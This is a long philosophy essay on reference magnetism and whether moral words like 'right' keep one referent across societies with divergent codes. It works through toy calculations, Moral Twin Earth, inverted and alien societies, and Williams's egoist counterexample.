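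Timothy Bays raised another limitation of the argument. Anyone who describes the interpretation about numbers believes in infinitely many numbers, so the argument can't easily apply to that person's own language. Williams replies that two people who accept arithmetic can still apply the argument to the language of a third person who is undecided whether infinitely many things exist.

Bays and Hawthorne both published commentaries alongside the paper. Hawthorne (2007), in *Craziness and metasemantics*, is often cited for the general worry that magnetism gives crazy results, but the argument about numbers is Williams's. In his notes, Williams credits Hawthorne with other points, including the worry that in a perfectly symmetrical universe, swapping each thing with its mirror twin would not reduce eligibility. Williams replies that the swapped meaning of "I", the twin of whoever is speaking,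 takes slightly longer to define than the ordinary meaning.

Hawthorne also asked whether the particles in the deeper worlds would be quarks. If they were, being a quark would be perfectly elite in our world but less elite in those worlds, contrary to the assumption that a property is equally elite in every possible world. Williams avoids this by treating them as different particles that play the same role. For moral words, the objection about rabbits and chairs matters more than any of these, because it needs no imaginary physics and threatens the kind of gap that the magnetist relies on.

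### Other ways of measuring eliteness

Both problems arise because Lewis measures every property by its distance from basic physics. One repair is to allow perfectly elite properties at larger scales. In his 2011 paper, Williams discusses a version he calls macronaturalism, on which we should expect to find such properties wherever there are laws, causes and real similarities, including in geology, biology and ecology. Jonathan Schaffer defended a similar view in 2004, on which all the sciences are equally good guides to which properties are elite. If being a rabbit is elite in its own right, extra layers beneath the quarks don't make it any less elite.

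Dorr and Hawthorne point out that this repair fits poorly with Lewis's claim that perfectly natural properties are independent of one another. The physical facts about an animal seem to settle whether it is a rabbit, so if physical and biological properties both count as perfectly natural, they aren't independent. Williams adds that if biological properties can be perfectly natural, it's unclear why psychological or even semantic ones can't be, in which case reference itself might be an elite relation and the theory would no longer explain reference in more basic terms.

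We also learn little from the sciences about chairs, or about "thick" moral words like "cruel", which describe and evaluate at the same time. A moral realist needs ethics, or something like it, to count as one of the respectable sciences. A sceptic will deny that it does, and biology and geology can't settle the dispute.

Another repair, sometimes called emergentism, takes degrees of eliteness as basic. On this view, being a rabbit is more elite than its gerrymandered neighbours, and definitions aren't needed to explain why. The view matches our judgements about particular pairs of properties because it starts from those judgements. In 2007 Williams considered it objectionable and ad hoc, largely because of arguments Sider had published in 1996.

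His 2011 paper raises a more specific difficulty. Interpretations assign referents to many words at once, so a magnetist needs to rank whole interpretations, and a ranking of properties doesn't always provide this. Williams imagines three interpretations, A, B and C, of a language whose only ordinary words are "rock", "tree" and "human":

| Word | Most elite referent | Next | Least elite referent |
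|---|---|---|---|
| "rock" | A's | B's | C's |
| "tree" | B's | C's | A's |
| "human" | C's | A's | B's |

A does better than B on two of the three words, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two. The same cycle can arise when three people vote on three options. Adding up amounts of eliteness would break the cycle, but a magnetist who takes comparisons as basic has to assume the amounts as well. Williams notes that the more structure we assume, the less attractive it is to leave that structure unexplained.

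Mark van Roojen, whose 2006 paper first used eligibility to answer Moral Twin Earth, suggested making eliteness relative to a discipline. The properties that matter in chemistry need not be the ones that matter in ethics, so goodness doesn't have to compete with electric charge. This is appealing, but the magnetist then has to say which discipline a word belongs to before saying what it refers to, and on Moral Twin Earth that is most of the question. If people there are doing ethics as we are, the elite property of ethics attracts their word "good" as well as ours. If they are engaged in a different discipline with its own elite properties, the universal-law property might be one of them. It would be circular to say that they are doing ethics because they are talking about goodness. A magnetist could say instead that they are doing ethics because they use "good" to decide what to do and whom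 to blame, but then the word's practical role does much to determine its reference, which eliteness was supposed to do.

The remaining option drops the link with objective structure. Williams's 2011 paper describes a "parochial" version, in which we measure the length of definitions in the interpreter's own language, such as English. The properties that English speakers already have words for would then be the most eligible. Suppose that French speakers apply "vert" to a slightly bluer range of shades than English speakers call "green". It seems clear that "vert" refers to that range, but the parochial theory would presumably make it refer to greenness. A speaker could also make a class of jumbled objects as eligible as rabbits by pointing to it with the word "that". And the theory gives strange results for aliens whose surroundings contain important things that English has no words for.

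In the moral case, the parochial theory favours the interpreter. English has the word "good", so for an English-speaking theorist, the property that "good" refers to on Earth is as eligible as possible, and the Twin Earthlings are misapplying their word for it. A theorist on Moral Twin Earth would draw the opposite conclusion about us. Each theorist can explain why the two planets seem to disagree, but they assign different referents to the same words, and the theory gives us no reason to prefer one theorist's answer. The same problem arises if eligibility is relative to the interpreter's interests rather than to a language, whenever those interests differ. A realist wants both planets to be talking about a single property, whoever is interpreting them.

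### Setting the weight by what words evidently mean

None of these measures determines how much weight eligibility should have against usage. A magnetist might hope to derive that weight from the reason eligibility matters. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, asks why a property's being metaphysically fundamental should make words more likely to refer to it, especially when no speaker has any idea that it is fundamental. He imagines a theorist, Crazy Cate, who keeps the structure of Lewis's theory but measures definitions from a scrambled list of properties. He argues that the choice between her list and Lewis's might ultimately be a matter of convention, although one choice may be objectively the best.

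A deeper motivation comes from Lewis's general view that the best theory of anything balances simplicity against fit with the data. He holds that words have the meanings that the best theory of a community's language assigns them. He measures a theory's simplicity by its length when stated in elite terms, so on Williams's reading, eligibility is just the simplicity of a semantic theory. This suggests giving eligibility whatever weight good scientists give simplicity. They often accept a simple curve that misses a few data points, but they don't usually accept one that misses a third of them unless they can explain well why those measurements went wrong. So if the weight comes from scientific practice, it is probably modest, unless the magnetist can explain most of the misuse by some identifiable source of error. But nobody has worked out a general formula for trading simplicity against fit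 in science either.

Williams also describes a blunter reply, that we should judge a theory of reference by its predictions. If its results about what words refer to are plausible, and more so than its competitors' results, we have a reason to believe it even if we can't say why eliteness matters. He gives examples where override looks right. People once believed that whether two events are simultaneous doesn't depend on the observer's motion. It seems better to say that they were talking about simultaneity and were wrong about it than to look for some contrived property that makes their belief true. Williams says the same of mass, and of justice if people's ordinary beliefs about it turn out to be in deep tension.

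If we judge the theory by its predictions, then we can set the weight by them too. Suppose a fifth of the lumps that a community calls "gold" are pyrite, and that most of us would say that its word still refers to gold. Gold then fits their use less well than goldite does, by about 0.2. Suppose also that gold is more elite than goldite by 0.5. For "gold" to refer to gold, the weight has to satisfy

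$$w \times 0.5 > 0.2,$$

so it must be above 0.4.

"Jade" puts a limit on the other side. In the nineteenth century, mineralogists found that the stones people called "jade" were of two different kinds, jadeite and nephrite. Most people would say that "jade" covers both, and that the owner of a nephrite carving really does own a piece of jade. But jadeite on its own is presumably more elite than the combination of the two minerals. Suppose that it is more elite by 0.5, and that two-fifths of the stones that people call "jade" are nephrite, so that restricting the word to jadeite costs 0.4 in fit. For the word to cover both minerals, we need

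$$w \times 0.5 < 0.4,$$

so the weight must be below 0.8. Together, "gold" and "jade" put the weight somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8.

In the earlier example, rightness is more elite than its rival by 0.6, so these weights give a pull of between 0.24 and 0.48. Since the rival fits people's judgements at 0.95, "right" refers to rightness only if rightness fits better than 0.71 at the lowest weight, or 0.47 at the highest. People could therefore be wrong about right and wrong in up to about 29% of cases at the lowest weight, or 53% at the highest, and still be talking about rightness. That allows for a lot of disagreement, but a society that inverted our moral code would be far over either limit.

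Other words might not fit into the range. Suppose there is some neat physical property close to redness that fits our use of "red" 0.1 less well than redness does but is more elite by 0.5. "Red" evidently doesn't refer to that property, so the weight would have to be below 0.2, which "gold" has already ruled out. The magnetist could count the link between "red" and how things look as part of use. If that raises the loss to 0.25, the weight has to be below 0.5, which leaves a narrow range of 0.4 to 0.5. Here is how the three words constrain the weight, on these invented numbers:

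| Word | Evident referent | Competing candidate | Loss of fit | Gap in eliteness | Weight must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gold" | gold | goldite, which fits better | 0.2 | 0.5 | above 0.4 |
| "jade" | jadeite and nephrite | jadeite alone, which is more elite | 0.4 | 0.5 | below 0.8 |
| "red" | redness | a neat physical property, which is more elite | 0.25 | 0.5 | below 0.5 |

The lower limit is the least secure, because "gold" may not be a case of override if its users defer to assayers. The simultaneity example may be more robust, because the belief that simultaneity doesn't depend on motion was central to how people thought about time, but a similar objection could apply. Without a clear case of override, the weight could be anything from zero to the upper limit that "red" or "jade" sets.

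We can also use "jade" to test whether the proportion of misuse is what matters. At a weight of 0.5, the pull towards jadeite is 0.25. So if only a tenth of the stones called "jade" had been nephrite, the word would have referred to jadeite alone, and nephrite carvings would not have been jade. This might be right, since when dealers sell serpentine as jade, we say that they are selling fakes. But we might also say this because buyers defer to gemmologists, who don't count serpentine as jade.

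### Carrying the weight over to moral words

A more basic problem is that the predictions depend only on the product of the weight and the gap in eliteness. If we halved every gap and doubled the weight, every prediction would stay the same. So "gold" and "jade" don't show how strong the pull is on "right" unless we can place the gap between rightness and its rival on the same scale as the gap between gold and goldite. If the gap for "right" is 0.6, the pull is considerable. If it is 0.05, weights between 0.4 and 0.8 give a pull of only 0.02 to 0.04, which is too small to override anything but a trivial difference in use.

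Dunaway and McPherson concede that their evidence supports only a ranking of properties by eliteness, which doesn't give the size of the gaps between them. The magnetist needs to compare those gaps. If we could judge that rightness exceeds its rival in eliteness by at least as much as gold exceeds goldite, then any weight on eliteness that lets gold override a loss of 0.2 would let rightness override at least as much.

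Dorr and Hawthorne note that Lewis wanted to ask whether one property is much more natural than another or only a little more. Being green seems much more natural than being grue, and any gap between cats and dogs seems small. It's less clear how to compare a moral property with a mineral. Facts about gold won't persuade a sceptic who thinks that no moral code is much more elite than the rest. So even if ordinary words determine how much weight eliteness has against usage, we still need a separate argument about how elite rightness is before we know how much misuse it can outweigh.

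### Why not a special weight for moral words?

A magnetist could avoid these limits by giving moral words a larger weight than other words. If "jade" has a weight of 0.6 and "right" a weight of 5, then "jade" covers both minerals and "right" refers to rightness in nearly every society. But the theory would then make an exception for moral words, and there are good reasons to avoid that.

Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, argues that we should assume by default that a semantic theory that works for other words will also work for moral ones, and that anyone who denies this has the burden of proof. One of his reasons is that words of all kinds combine in a single sentence. "Four good nurses helped" contains a number word, an evaluative word and a word for an occupation, and a theory of meaning has to derive the sentence's meaning from the meanings of its words. If "good" had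 a fundamentally different kind of meaning from "nurse", it would be hard to say how the two combine.

This argument doesn't quite rule out a special weight for moral words. The weight affects which property "good" refers to, but "good" would still refer to a property, as "nurse" does, so the two could combine in the usual way. A magnetist could therefore accept what Williamson says about how meanings combine and still hold that different words get their referents by different rules. But the argument about the burden of proof still applies. If a theory uses one weight for all words, we could in principle check its predictions about "right" against what it says about "gold" and "jade". With a special weight, nothing outside ethics bears on how strong the pull is for moral words, and the only reason to choose 5 would be that it gives the answer the realist wants about Moral Twin Earth. The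 theory would then restate the intuition that the two planets disagree without explaining it. A special weight would also undercut Dunaway and McPherson's case for magnetism, which depended on explaining stable and unstable words with a single theory.

It is also unclear which words would get the special weight. Williamson lists "polite", "dainty" and "dumpy" as normative words, along with "right" and "cruel", and he doubts that normative words are a uniform kind in any deep sense. Giving them all a weight of 5 would have bad results. Standards of politeness differ between countries, so it seems that "It's polite to finish everything on your plate" can be true when said in one country and false when said in another. If one code of manners were slightly more elite than the rest, say by 0.1, a weight of 5 would give it a pull of 0.5, and people in whole countries would be wrong about what is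 polite there.

The magnetist could restrict the special weight to words that people use to settle, all things considered, what to do. That would leave out "polite" and "legal chess move". The restriction might be principled if there were some reason for words with that role to be more sensitive to eliteness than others, but it isn't obvious what the reason would be. If the explanation is that such words must refer to whatever property people ought to be guided by, then their practical role fixes their referent whatever the weight is, and eliteness does little to determine it.

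## Does the pull reach a society with an inverted or alien moral code?

In the toy theory, the pull towards rightness is the same however people use the word. So a pull strong enough to make people on Moral Twin Earth talk about rightness will be just as strong for people with much stranger codes, provided their rival property is no more elite. Critics object that this makes the theory too strong.

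Part of the objection is about the amount of error. When an interpretation makes nearly everything people say false, interpreters usually blame the interpretation. If a linguist has translated a word as "edible" and then notices that people apply it to gravel and never to the bread they eat, she corrects her translation rather than concluding that they are wrong about what is edible. Mistakes about gold are easier to believe in, because pyrite looks like gold. But the pull works the same whether or not anyone can explain how a society came to be so wrong.

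Another objection is that the theory ignores good evidence about what people are talking about. A strange moral code can be orderly. Its followers teach it to their children and correct one another when they slip, and a visitor could learn to predict which acts they will call "right". We find out what most words mean from patterns of use like these, but a very strong pull would make them irrelevant to what the society means by "right".

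A magnetist can avoid the objection by giving eligibility less weight, but then some societies that do seem wrong about rightness will turn out to mean something else by their word. A society with a divergent code may be badly wrong about rightness, or its word may not mean "right". The arguments for each verdict change as the code gets stranger.

### From cheated tourists to collected scalps

Imagine a society whose moral judgements match ours, except that its members think it fine to mislead tourists about prices. Suppose that misleading them is wrong. A cheated tourist who says "That was wrong" and a shopkeeper who says "No, it wasn't" seem to disagree, and the shopkeeper will probably give reasons, such as that tourists are rich and expect it. This suggests that they are talking about the same thing and he is mistaken about it. Colour words give some support to the view that his word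 means something slightly different, since a community that calls a few orange shades "red" isn't making a mistake, but people don't give reasons for where red ends as the shopkeeper does for his judgement.

Real societies have approved of slavery, and it is very plausible that they were wrong about rightness. Defenders of slavery often relied on false claims about the people they enslaved. Abolitionists argued with them from principles that both sides professed, and when opinion changed, people said that slavery had been wrong all along, not that "wrong" had acquired a new meaning. Someone who thinks that slaveholders meant something different by "right" can point out that the slaveholders' judgements better fit a narrower property, something like rightness in dealings among free people.

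But slaveholders weren't the only people who used the word. In South Carolina in 1860, more than half of the population was enslaved, and presumably few of them thought that their enslavement was right. If their judgements count towards fit, rightness fits the society's use much better than it fits the slaveholders'. It would be strange to leave them out, since the word was part of their language too.

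R. M. Hare described a more distant case in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary lands on an island of cannibals whose most general word of commendation happens to be "good". He uses the word for people who are meek and gentle, while the islanders use it for people who are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average. Hare argued that if "good" only described people, the missionary and the islanders would be talking about different qualities and have nothing to dispute. But both use it to commend, so they disagree about whom to commend. New World Encyclopedia's *R. M. Hare* summarises his broader view that the reasons for moral statements differ between cultures, but all cultures with a moral language share the prescriptive element.

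Hare explains the disagreement between the missionary and the islanders by the fact that both use their words to commend, so he doesn't need the words to refer to the same property. A magnetist who accepts that they disagree has to explain it by coreference, even though the islanders apply their word to people who collect scalps and the missionary applies his to people who are gentle. It also isn't clear that the islanders' word means what ours does. Using a word to commend doesn't show that it's a moral word, because people also commend tennis players and wine. If the islanders only mean that someone is a good warrior, the missionary can agree with them. To conclude that they are wrong about goodness, we would need to know more than Hare tells us, for example that they resent the meek for being meek and feel guilty about their own gentleness.

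The three cases look like this in the toy theory, with invented numbers. The local rule is the property that best fits the society's judgements.

| Society | Fit of rightness | Fit of local rule | Gap in eliteness | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleads tourists | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.05 | above 0.60 |
| Approves of slavery | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.30 | above 0.50 |
| Admires scalp-collecting | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.60 | above 0.58 |

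The weight needed for magnetism to override usage doesn't rise steadily as usage diverges. A local rule that consists of rightness plus one exception is almost as elite as rightness, so the pull is tiny, and even a small loss of fit can outweigh it. "Gold" and "jade" allow a weight between 0.4 and 0.8, which doesn't settle any of the three cases. Under the stricter limit of 0.5 that "red" might impose, none of the three societies would be talking about rightness. That result seems worse for the tourists and slavery than for the scalps.

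### Normatively Inverted Twin Earth

Dunaway and McPherson's 2016 paper on reference magnetism considers an extreme case of divergent usage, Normatively Inverted Twin Earth. People there use moral words to deliberate, blame and criticise, as we do, but apply them to the opposite things. They would think it right to torture a stranger for fun and would feel guilty about rescuing a child from a pond.

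A society probably couldn't live by a complete inversion. If its members thought that they ought to lie, and usually did what they thought they ought to do, children could hardly learn the language. Parents also have to feed those children. So suppose that the inverts agree with us about a few things, and that rightness fits 0.15 of their judgements. An inverted property, which covers almost exactly what they call "right", fits 0.90. If rightness is more elite by 0.6, their word refers to rightness only if

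$$w \times 0.6 > 0.90 - 0.15,$$

so the weight must be above 1.25. "Jade" allows at most 0.8. At a weight of 1.25, the pull towards jadeite would be 0.625, and "jade" would refer to jadeite alone even if three-fifths of the stones that people call "jade" were nephrite.

This answers the "too strong" objection for any magnetist who accepts the limits from ordinary words. Those limits allow a pull of at most 0.48, well short of the 0.75 needed for the theory to imply that the inverts are in near-total error. But the inverts use "right" to decide what to do and whom to blame, and that was the main reason for thinking that Earthlings and Moral Twin Earthlings disagree. Anyone persuaded by that reason in the Twin Earth case may well feel that the inverts disagree with us too, and would then find the pull too weak.

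The inverts' reliability is one reason to think their word doesn't mean "right". If it does, they are wrong 85% of the time, whereas someone guessing by coin toss would be wrong about half the time. An error rate that high is hard to reach by accident, so they must be detecting the difference between right and wrong quite accurately. A visitor who had lost her own moral sense could do well by doing the opposite of what they advised. With most words, this would be good evidence that we had translated "right" and "wrong" the wrong way round.

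But swapping the translations gives them the absurd beliefs that everyone has strong reason to do what is wrong and that people deserve blame for avoiding it. So the inverts either have absurd beliefs about which acts are right, or have sensible beliefs about which acts are wrong and absurd beliefs about how to respond to them. We can't choose between these translations by how well they fit the inverts' judgements about acts, because the question is how much those judgements should count.

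### Could their word refer to prohibition?

The calculation gave rightness an advantage of 0.6 in eliteness, which may be too generous. If rightness marks an objective division in reality, wrongness presumably marks the same division and is about as elite. Eliteness would then not favour rightness, however heavily it was weighted. The inverts' "ought" would refer to being prohibited, because that fits their judgements much better than what people ought to do.

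Dunaway and McPherson reply that prohibition has the wrong structure to be the referent. This could mean that prohibited actions often can't be done together. Someone who sees a child drowning in the pond ought to pull her out, and is prohibited from doing many other things, such as walking on or staying to film. People use the deliberative "ought" to settle what to do, and they generally accept that if they ought to do each of two things, they can do both. If "ought" meant "is prohibited from", an invert beside the pond ought to walk on and also ought to stay and film, which is impossible. So prohibition fits how the inverts reason with "ought" much less well than it fits their lists of examples.

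The reply works for prohibition, but the inverts' "ought" could refer to being the worst available option. Usually only one option is the worst, or a few are tied, so this property can settle what to do. It also seems about as elite as being the best option. On a consequentialist view, the definitions of the act that produces the most happiness and the act that produces the least differ by one word, so it is hard to see why only the best act should be a magnet. A deontologist is better placed, because a theory of duties and permissions needn't rank all the options on one scale and may have no simple mirror image.

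### How much of use is the practical role?

Dunaway and McPherson also reply that the links between moral words, blame and agency are part of use. Sentences that express these links, such as "People who do what isn't right deserve blame" and "If only one option is right, that settles what to do", can be called role sentences. Suppose that they make up 60% of the inverts' use of "right" and judgements about acts make up the other 40%. Suppose also that every role sentence is true if "right" refers to rightness, but only 0.3 of them are true if it refers to the inverted property. The fit of rightness is then

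$$0.4 \times 0.15 + 0.6 \times 1.0 = 0.66,$$

and the fit of the inverted property is

$$0.4 \times 0.90 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.54.$$

Rightness leads by 0.12 on use alone, so the inverts would still be badly wrong about rightness if eligibility had no weight. The case therefore doesn't show that magnetism is too strong or too weak. But someone who thought that no property was more elite than any other could explain the inverts' disagreement with us in the same way.

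The result depends on role sentences making up 60% of use. On these scores, rightness fits better only if their share is above about 52%. At 30%, the share in the earlier example of links between words, rightness scores about 0.41 and the inverted property 0.72, so the word refers to rightness only if the weight on eliteness is above about 0.53. "Gold" and "jade" allow that much weight, but "red" might not.

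It isn't obvious how to measure the true share. If we counted sentences, it would be tiny, since people make countless judgements about particular acts but accept perhaps a few dozen general claims about blame and reasons. A magnetist could reply that the general claims should count for more because people hold them much more firmly. Most of us would give up any one judgement about an act before giving up the idea that wrongdoing can deserve blame. That seems right, but the inverts could give up a thousand of their judgements and still be inverts, so what matters is how firmly they hold the whole pattern. They may hold it just as firmly as their ideas about blame.

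The perfect score for rightness on role sentences is also doubtful, because the role sentences about people's actual feelings and motives fit the inverted property better, just as they fit the local property better on Moral Twin Earth. Suppose that half of the role sentences are about reasons and desert, where rightness scores 1.0 and the inverted property 0.1, and half are about feelings and motives, where rightness scores 0.2 and the inverted property 0.9. If role sentences still make up 60% of use, rightness now scores 0.42 overall and the inverted property 0.66. Eligibility is therefore necessary again, and its weight has to be above 0.4, although "gold" suggests that the weight is at least that high. This is the most favourable version for a magnetist, because practical role and eliteness each make up for what the other can't do. It still relies on a gap of 0.6 in eligibility, which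 requires that rightness have no elite mirror image.

The assumption that reasons and desert favour rightness is itself a moral one, which a sceptic would reject. Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, openly accepts assumptions of this kind. He derives the stability of "wrong" from first-order normative assumptions and "substantive" radical interpretation, and distinguishes this explanation from existing ones that use reference magnetism. Radical interpretation means working out what people think and mean from their behaviour and surroundings, by finding the interpretation that makes the best sense of them. In the substantive version, making sense of people involves finding them reasonable by standards that require more than consistency. Suppose people blame others for whatever they judge to be "wrong". If it is reasonable to blame people for wrongdoing and unreasonable to blame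 them for failing some other test, then reading "wrong" as wrongness makes their blaming more reasonable.

Interpreting the inverts' "wrong" as wrongness, though, makes their practice of blame more reasonable and their beliefs less reasonable, since they blame rescuers and believe that rescuing is wrong. An interpreter has to decide which matters more. This is the problem of the 60% again, except that the interpreter can now consider what is reasonable as well as count sentences.

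Dunaway and McPherson's remaining reply is that it is unclear whether the inverts disagree with us at all. If it is unclear, the theory can give their word a different referent without being refuted. This reply has some force. An Earthling and a Moral Twin Earthling can argue about killing one person to save several because they agree about most other killings and can compare the cases. We share almost no such judgments with an invert. When we say that the child will drown, he takes that as a reason to leave her there. The sense that two people are discussing the same question may depend on this overlap as well as on practical role. If it does, it should fade as the overlap shrinks.

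But he and we would certainly be in conflict at the edge of the pond, and many people would say that he thinks we ought to leave her and we think we ought not to. The reply is therefore a reason for caution about the case, but it doesn't give positive support to the verdict that his word has a different meaning. It is also hard to reconcile with the appeal to blame and agency. If those links make up most of the word's use, the inverts do refer to rightness, and it should be fairly clear that they disagree with us.

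### Heaps of pebbles and helium

Some imaginary codes have no connection to harm or help, not even an inverted one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 parable *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* describes a species that cares only about putting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. Their philosophers agree that the only justified reason to eat or mate is to sort pebbles, but nobody in the species can say what makes a heap correct. An early leader named Biko proclaimed a heap of 91 to be correct, and centuries later the descendants of his successors scattered all the heaps of 91, including one he had made from precious gems. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19. Heap Relativists think that opinions about heaps have changed at random, without progress.

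The species in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* sorts pebbles into prime numbers. One reader commented that a superintelligent outsider would easily see that these beings were talking about primes, even if they didn't see it themselves. The fit with primality very strongly supports the verdict that their word "correct" doesn't mean "right". Primality matches almost all of their judgements, and they abandon exceptions such as 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103) when they see the factors. Its very short definition also makes it a good candidate for an elite property. If eliteness does anything here, it helps to explain why Biko's followers were wrong about 91, rather than using a word that meant "prime or 91".

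So the "too strong" objection has no force against "correct", but it has more against the heap-sorters' other words. They also apply "should" and "justified" to acts. The rival candidate for what "should" picks out is then something like producing the most prime heaps, which fits 0.98 of their judgements about acts, while what they really should do fits perhaps 0.05. If role sentences get the same 60% weight and the same scores as for the inverts, the real property scores 0.62 and the rival 0.57. Their "should" would therefore mean what ours does, and they would be mistaken about nearly everything they think they should do.

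This is the original objection again, now aimed at the share of use assigned to practical role. If practical role counts for 60% of use, the realist can say that the inverts are talking about what we call morality, but must say the same of a species that thinks only about heaps. Some people will accept that. A heap-sorter who works out that 1,957 has factors is right about heaps, and if she concludes that everyone should drop everything and scatter the heap, she is wrong about what people should do. Some words in her language can be about heaps and others about morality, which is a more plausible description than treating all of her talk as confused morality or all of it as arithmetic.

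Joe Carlsmith gives a version without mathematics in *Alienation and meta-ethics*. He asks whether it could turn out that people should maximise the amount of helium, even if nobody would ever see the appeal. He imagines aliens who are attuned to this fact and are aghast that we waste our time on games and love. If aliens talked this way but there were no such fact, would they be wrong about what anyone should do?

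*Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell's reply to Carlsmith, supports saying that such a society is mistaken. Chappell argues that we know maximising helium isn't the ultimate good because people matter and helium doesn't. A view on which the right act must appeal to the agent after ideal reflection would also rule out helium for us, but for what he considers the wrong reason. A fool might want only to maximise helium even after ideal reflection, and we should be able to say that the fool is mistaken.

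That argument shows more about the fool's acts than about his words. If people matter and helium doesn't, he shouldn't spend his life making helium, whatever he means by "should". If his word doesn't mean "should", we can still condemn everything he does, but we can no longer claim that he has a false belief about what he should do. Carlsmith describes the same loss in his discussion of an imaginary machine that cares only about making paperclips. On some theories of moral language, "The paperclipper shouldn't kill Bob" is true when we say it, and "I should kill Bob" is true when the paperclipper says it. We can still fight or restrain the machine, but we can't show that it is mistaken about its basic reasons, as the realist hoped to.

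It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Clarke-Doane argues that knowing everything about a twin of the normative property would be practically as bad as having false normative beliefs, because either would lead us to do the wrong thing. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knew both sets of facts would still have to decide which to consult. So a magnetist who wants to say that the helium aliens are wrong about what they should do needs a reason other than that their actions are bad.

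An older dispute between the Oxford philosophers R. M. Hare and Philippa Foot divides along similar lines. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.3.3, “Ideals”* reports that they disagreed about the claim that it is wrong to run around a tree right-handed. Foot thought the claim was unintelligible, because some criteria are internal to the moral point of view and nobody can simply choose others, while Hare thought it was intelligible but false. If Foot is right, practical role isn't enough to make a word moral, and beings who blamed one another for failing to make helium wouldn't be making moral claims, though they could be if Hare is right.

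Whether the pull reaches an alien society seems to depend on whether the aliens have a word that works like "should". One reader of Carlsmith's essay said he wouldn't agree that the paperclipper "should" make paperclips, partly because it doesn't endorse any moral theory. The reply in the discussion was that we can imagine a paperclipper that moralises about paperclips, in general terms and for everyone. A machine that only wants paperclips may have no word with the role of "should", which would leave the pull no word to act on. The reader suggested that the moralising one starts to look less different from us, because we might be able to reason with it, for example by asking whether it would want to be in pain.

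If questions like that can move the helium aliens, their dispositions already match what people should do more closely than their slogans suggest, and they are probably wrong about a subject we share. If nothing could move them, the only evidence that they mean "should" is the role the word plays for them. Eliteness is little help, and on Lewis's measure it works against the realist. Helium atoms are those with two protons, so producing the most helium has a far shorter physical definition than producing the most happiness.

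### Alien fundamental properties

Moral properties could have rivals that are elite on anyone's account, even if the magnetist denies that closeness to physics is what makes a moral property elite. Lewis called a fundamental property "alien" if nothing in our world has it. In another world, some acts might strengthen a fundamental field that doesn't exist here, and people might call exactly those acts "right". The property of strengthening the field might be as elite as any property could be. If eliteness attracts reference, their word would seem to refer to that property, although they use the word to deliberate and blame as we use ours. The reference of "right" would then be much less stable than the magnetist hoped.

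On Dunaway and McPherson's theory, the existence of such a property isn't a threat by itself, because eligibility is added to fit and doesn't replace it. Electric charge is already perfectly elite, and nobody worries that "ought" refers to it. Suppose the alien property has an eliteness of 1.0 and rightness has 0.9. If eliteness has a weight of 0.5, the alien property's advantage is only 0.05, so a moral word could refer to it instead of rightness only where it fits the word's use at least nearly as well. It can't fit that well in our world, where no act has it. This is so even though eliteness is necessary, since a property can be very elite in every world and still fit nobody's use in most of them.

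In the world with the field, the outcome again depends on practical role. Suppose that rightness fits 0.15 of the people's judgements about acts, the alien property fits 0.95, and the role scores are the same as in the first calculation for the inverts. If role sentences make up 60% of use, rightness wins at a weight of 0.5, with a total of 0.66 + 0.45 = 1.11 against 0.56 + 0.50 = 1.06 for the alien property. It also wins at a weight of 0.8, but more narrowly. If role sentences make up 30% of use, the alien property wins at every weight, because it both fits better and is more elite. "Right" would then behave like "water" on Putnam's Twin Earth, with a referent that changes with the surroundings.

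The magnetist can therefore keep the reference of "right" stable in the world with the field if strengthening the field gives nobody a reason to act, and if that fact does much to determine what the word refers to. An alien property that did give people reasons would also fit the role sentences. Rightness would then have no advantage over it in eliteness or practical role, and the people's own judgements would determine what their word "right" referred to.

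## What if the divergent usage fits another equally privileged property?

Economists, psychologists and philosophers already study several properties of actions that look like candidates for being as elite as rightness, so a rival needn't come from a world with different physics. In *Normative Realism*, Schroeter and Schroeter (2013) ask whether a realist can explain how people with different moral views refer to one property without claiming that those people would end up agreeing. They mention four candidates: conventional morality, maximising one's preferences, maximising human flourishing, and conforming to Kant's categorical imperative in its original, universal-law form. If all four are basic joints in nature, they write, "being a joint of nature won't help".

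The case of the inverted society raised the worry that the pull of reference magnetism might be too strong. Here, however strong the pull is, it could still fail to keep two societies talking about the same thing, because it draws their words towards different properties.

### A society of egoists

In his 2018 paper on normative reference magnets, Williams turns this worry into a counterexample. He imagines a community of egoists, who think the right act for a person is whatever best serves that person's own interests. Acts that fall short of this are imprudent. If one of them gives a kidney to a stranger for nothing in return, her neighbours judge that she did something "wrong" and blame her, and presumably she feels guilty. Their word therefore has the same practical role as our "wrong", although they apply it to imprudent acts.

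Williams then supposes that imprudence has a basic explanatory role outside morality, perhaps in economics, in psychology, or in the theory of what people have reason to do for their own sake. Dunaway and McPherson count the basic properties of any serious science as perfectly elite, so on their view imprudence would be exactly as elite as wrongness. Let the eliteness of both be 1, and suppose that wrongness fits 0.60 of the egoists' judgements while imprudence fits 0.95. Their word refers to wrongness only if

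$$0.60 + w > 0.95 + w,$$

which is false whatever $w$ is. Imprudence leads by 0.35 at a weight of 0.4, and by the same 0.35 at a weight of 5. A realist who wanted to make the pull stronger could multiply the weight by a thousand and change nothing.

The two properties needn't be exactly level, since a small gap in eliteness gives only a small pull at any weight that "jade" allows.

Counting the practical role as part of use helps less than it did with the inverts, because imprudence fits some of the sentences that link moral words together quite well. If people have reason to look after themselves, then "There is a strong reason not to do what is wrong" is largely true when "wrong" means imprudent. But "People who do wrong deserve blame" comes out false, since someone who neglects her own interests is usually foolish rather than blameworthy. Suppose that wrongness scores 0.9 on these role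 sentences and imprudence 0.7. Even if the role sentences make up 60% of use, wrongness scores 0.78 overall and imprudence 0.80. Wrongness would come out ahead only if their share were above about 64%, and eligibility would not affect the result.

The example also works with properties other than egoism. Williams mentions acts caused by certain chemical agents and acts that people select by some quick but faulty rule of thumb. A society might condemn whatever people do under the influence of a particular drug, and pharmacologists might need that property in their theories. Any elite property of actions other than wrongness will do, provided that some possible society mistakes it for wrongness. Williams therefore calls the problem "a structural defect, not a puncture to be patched".

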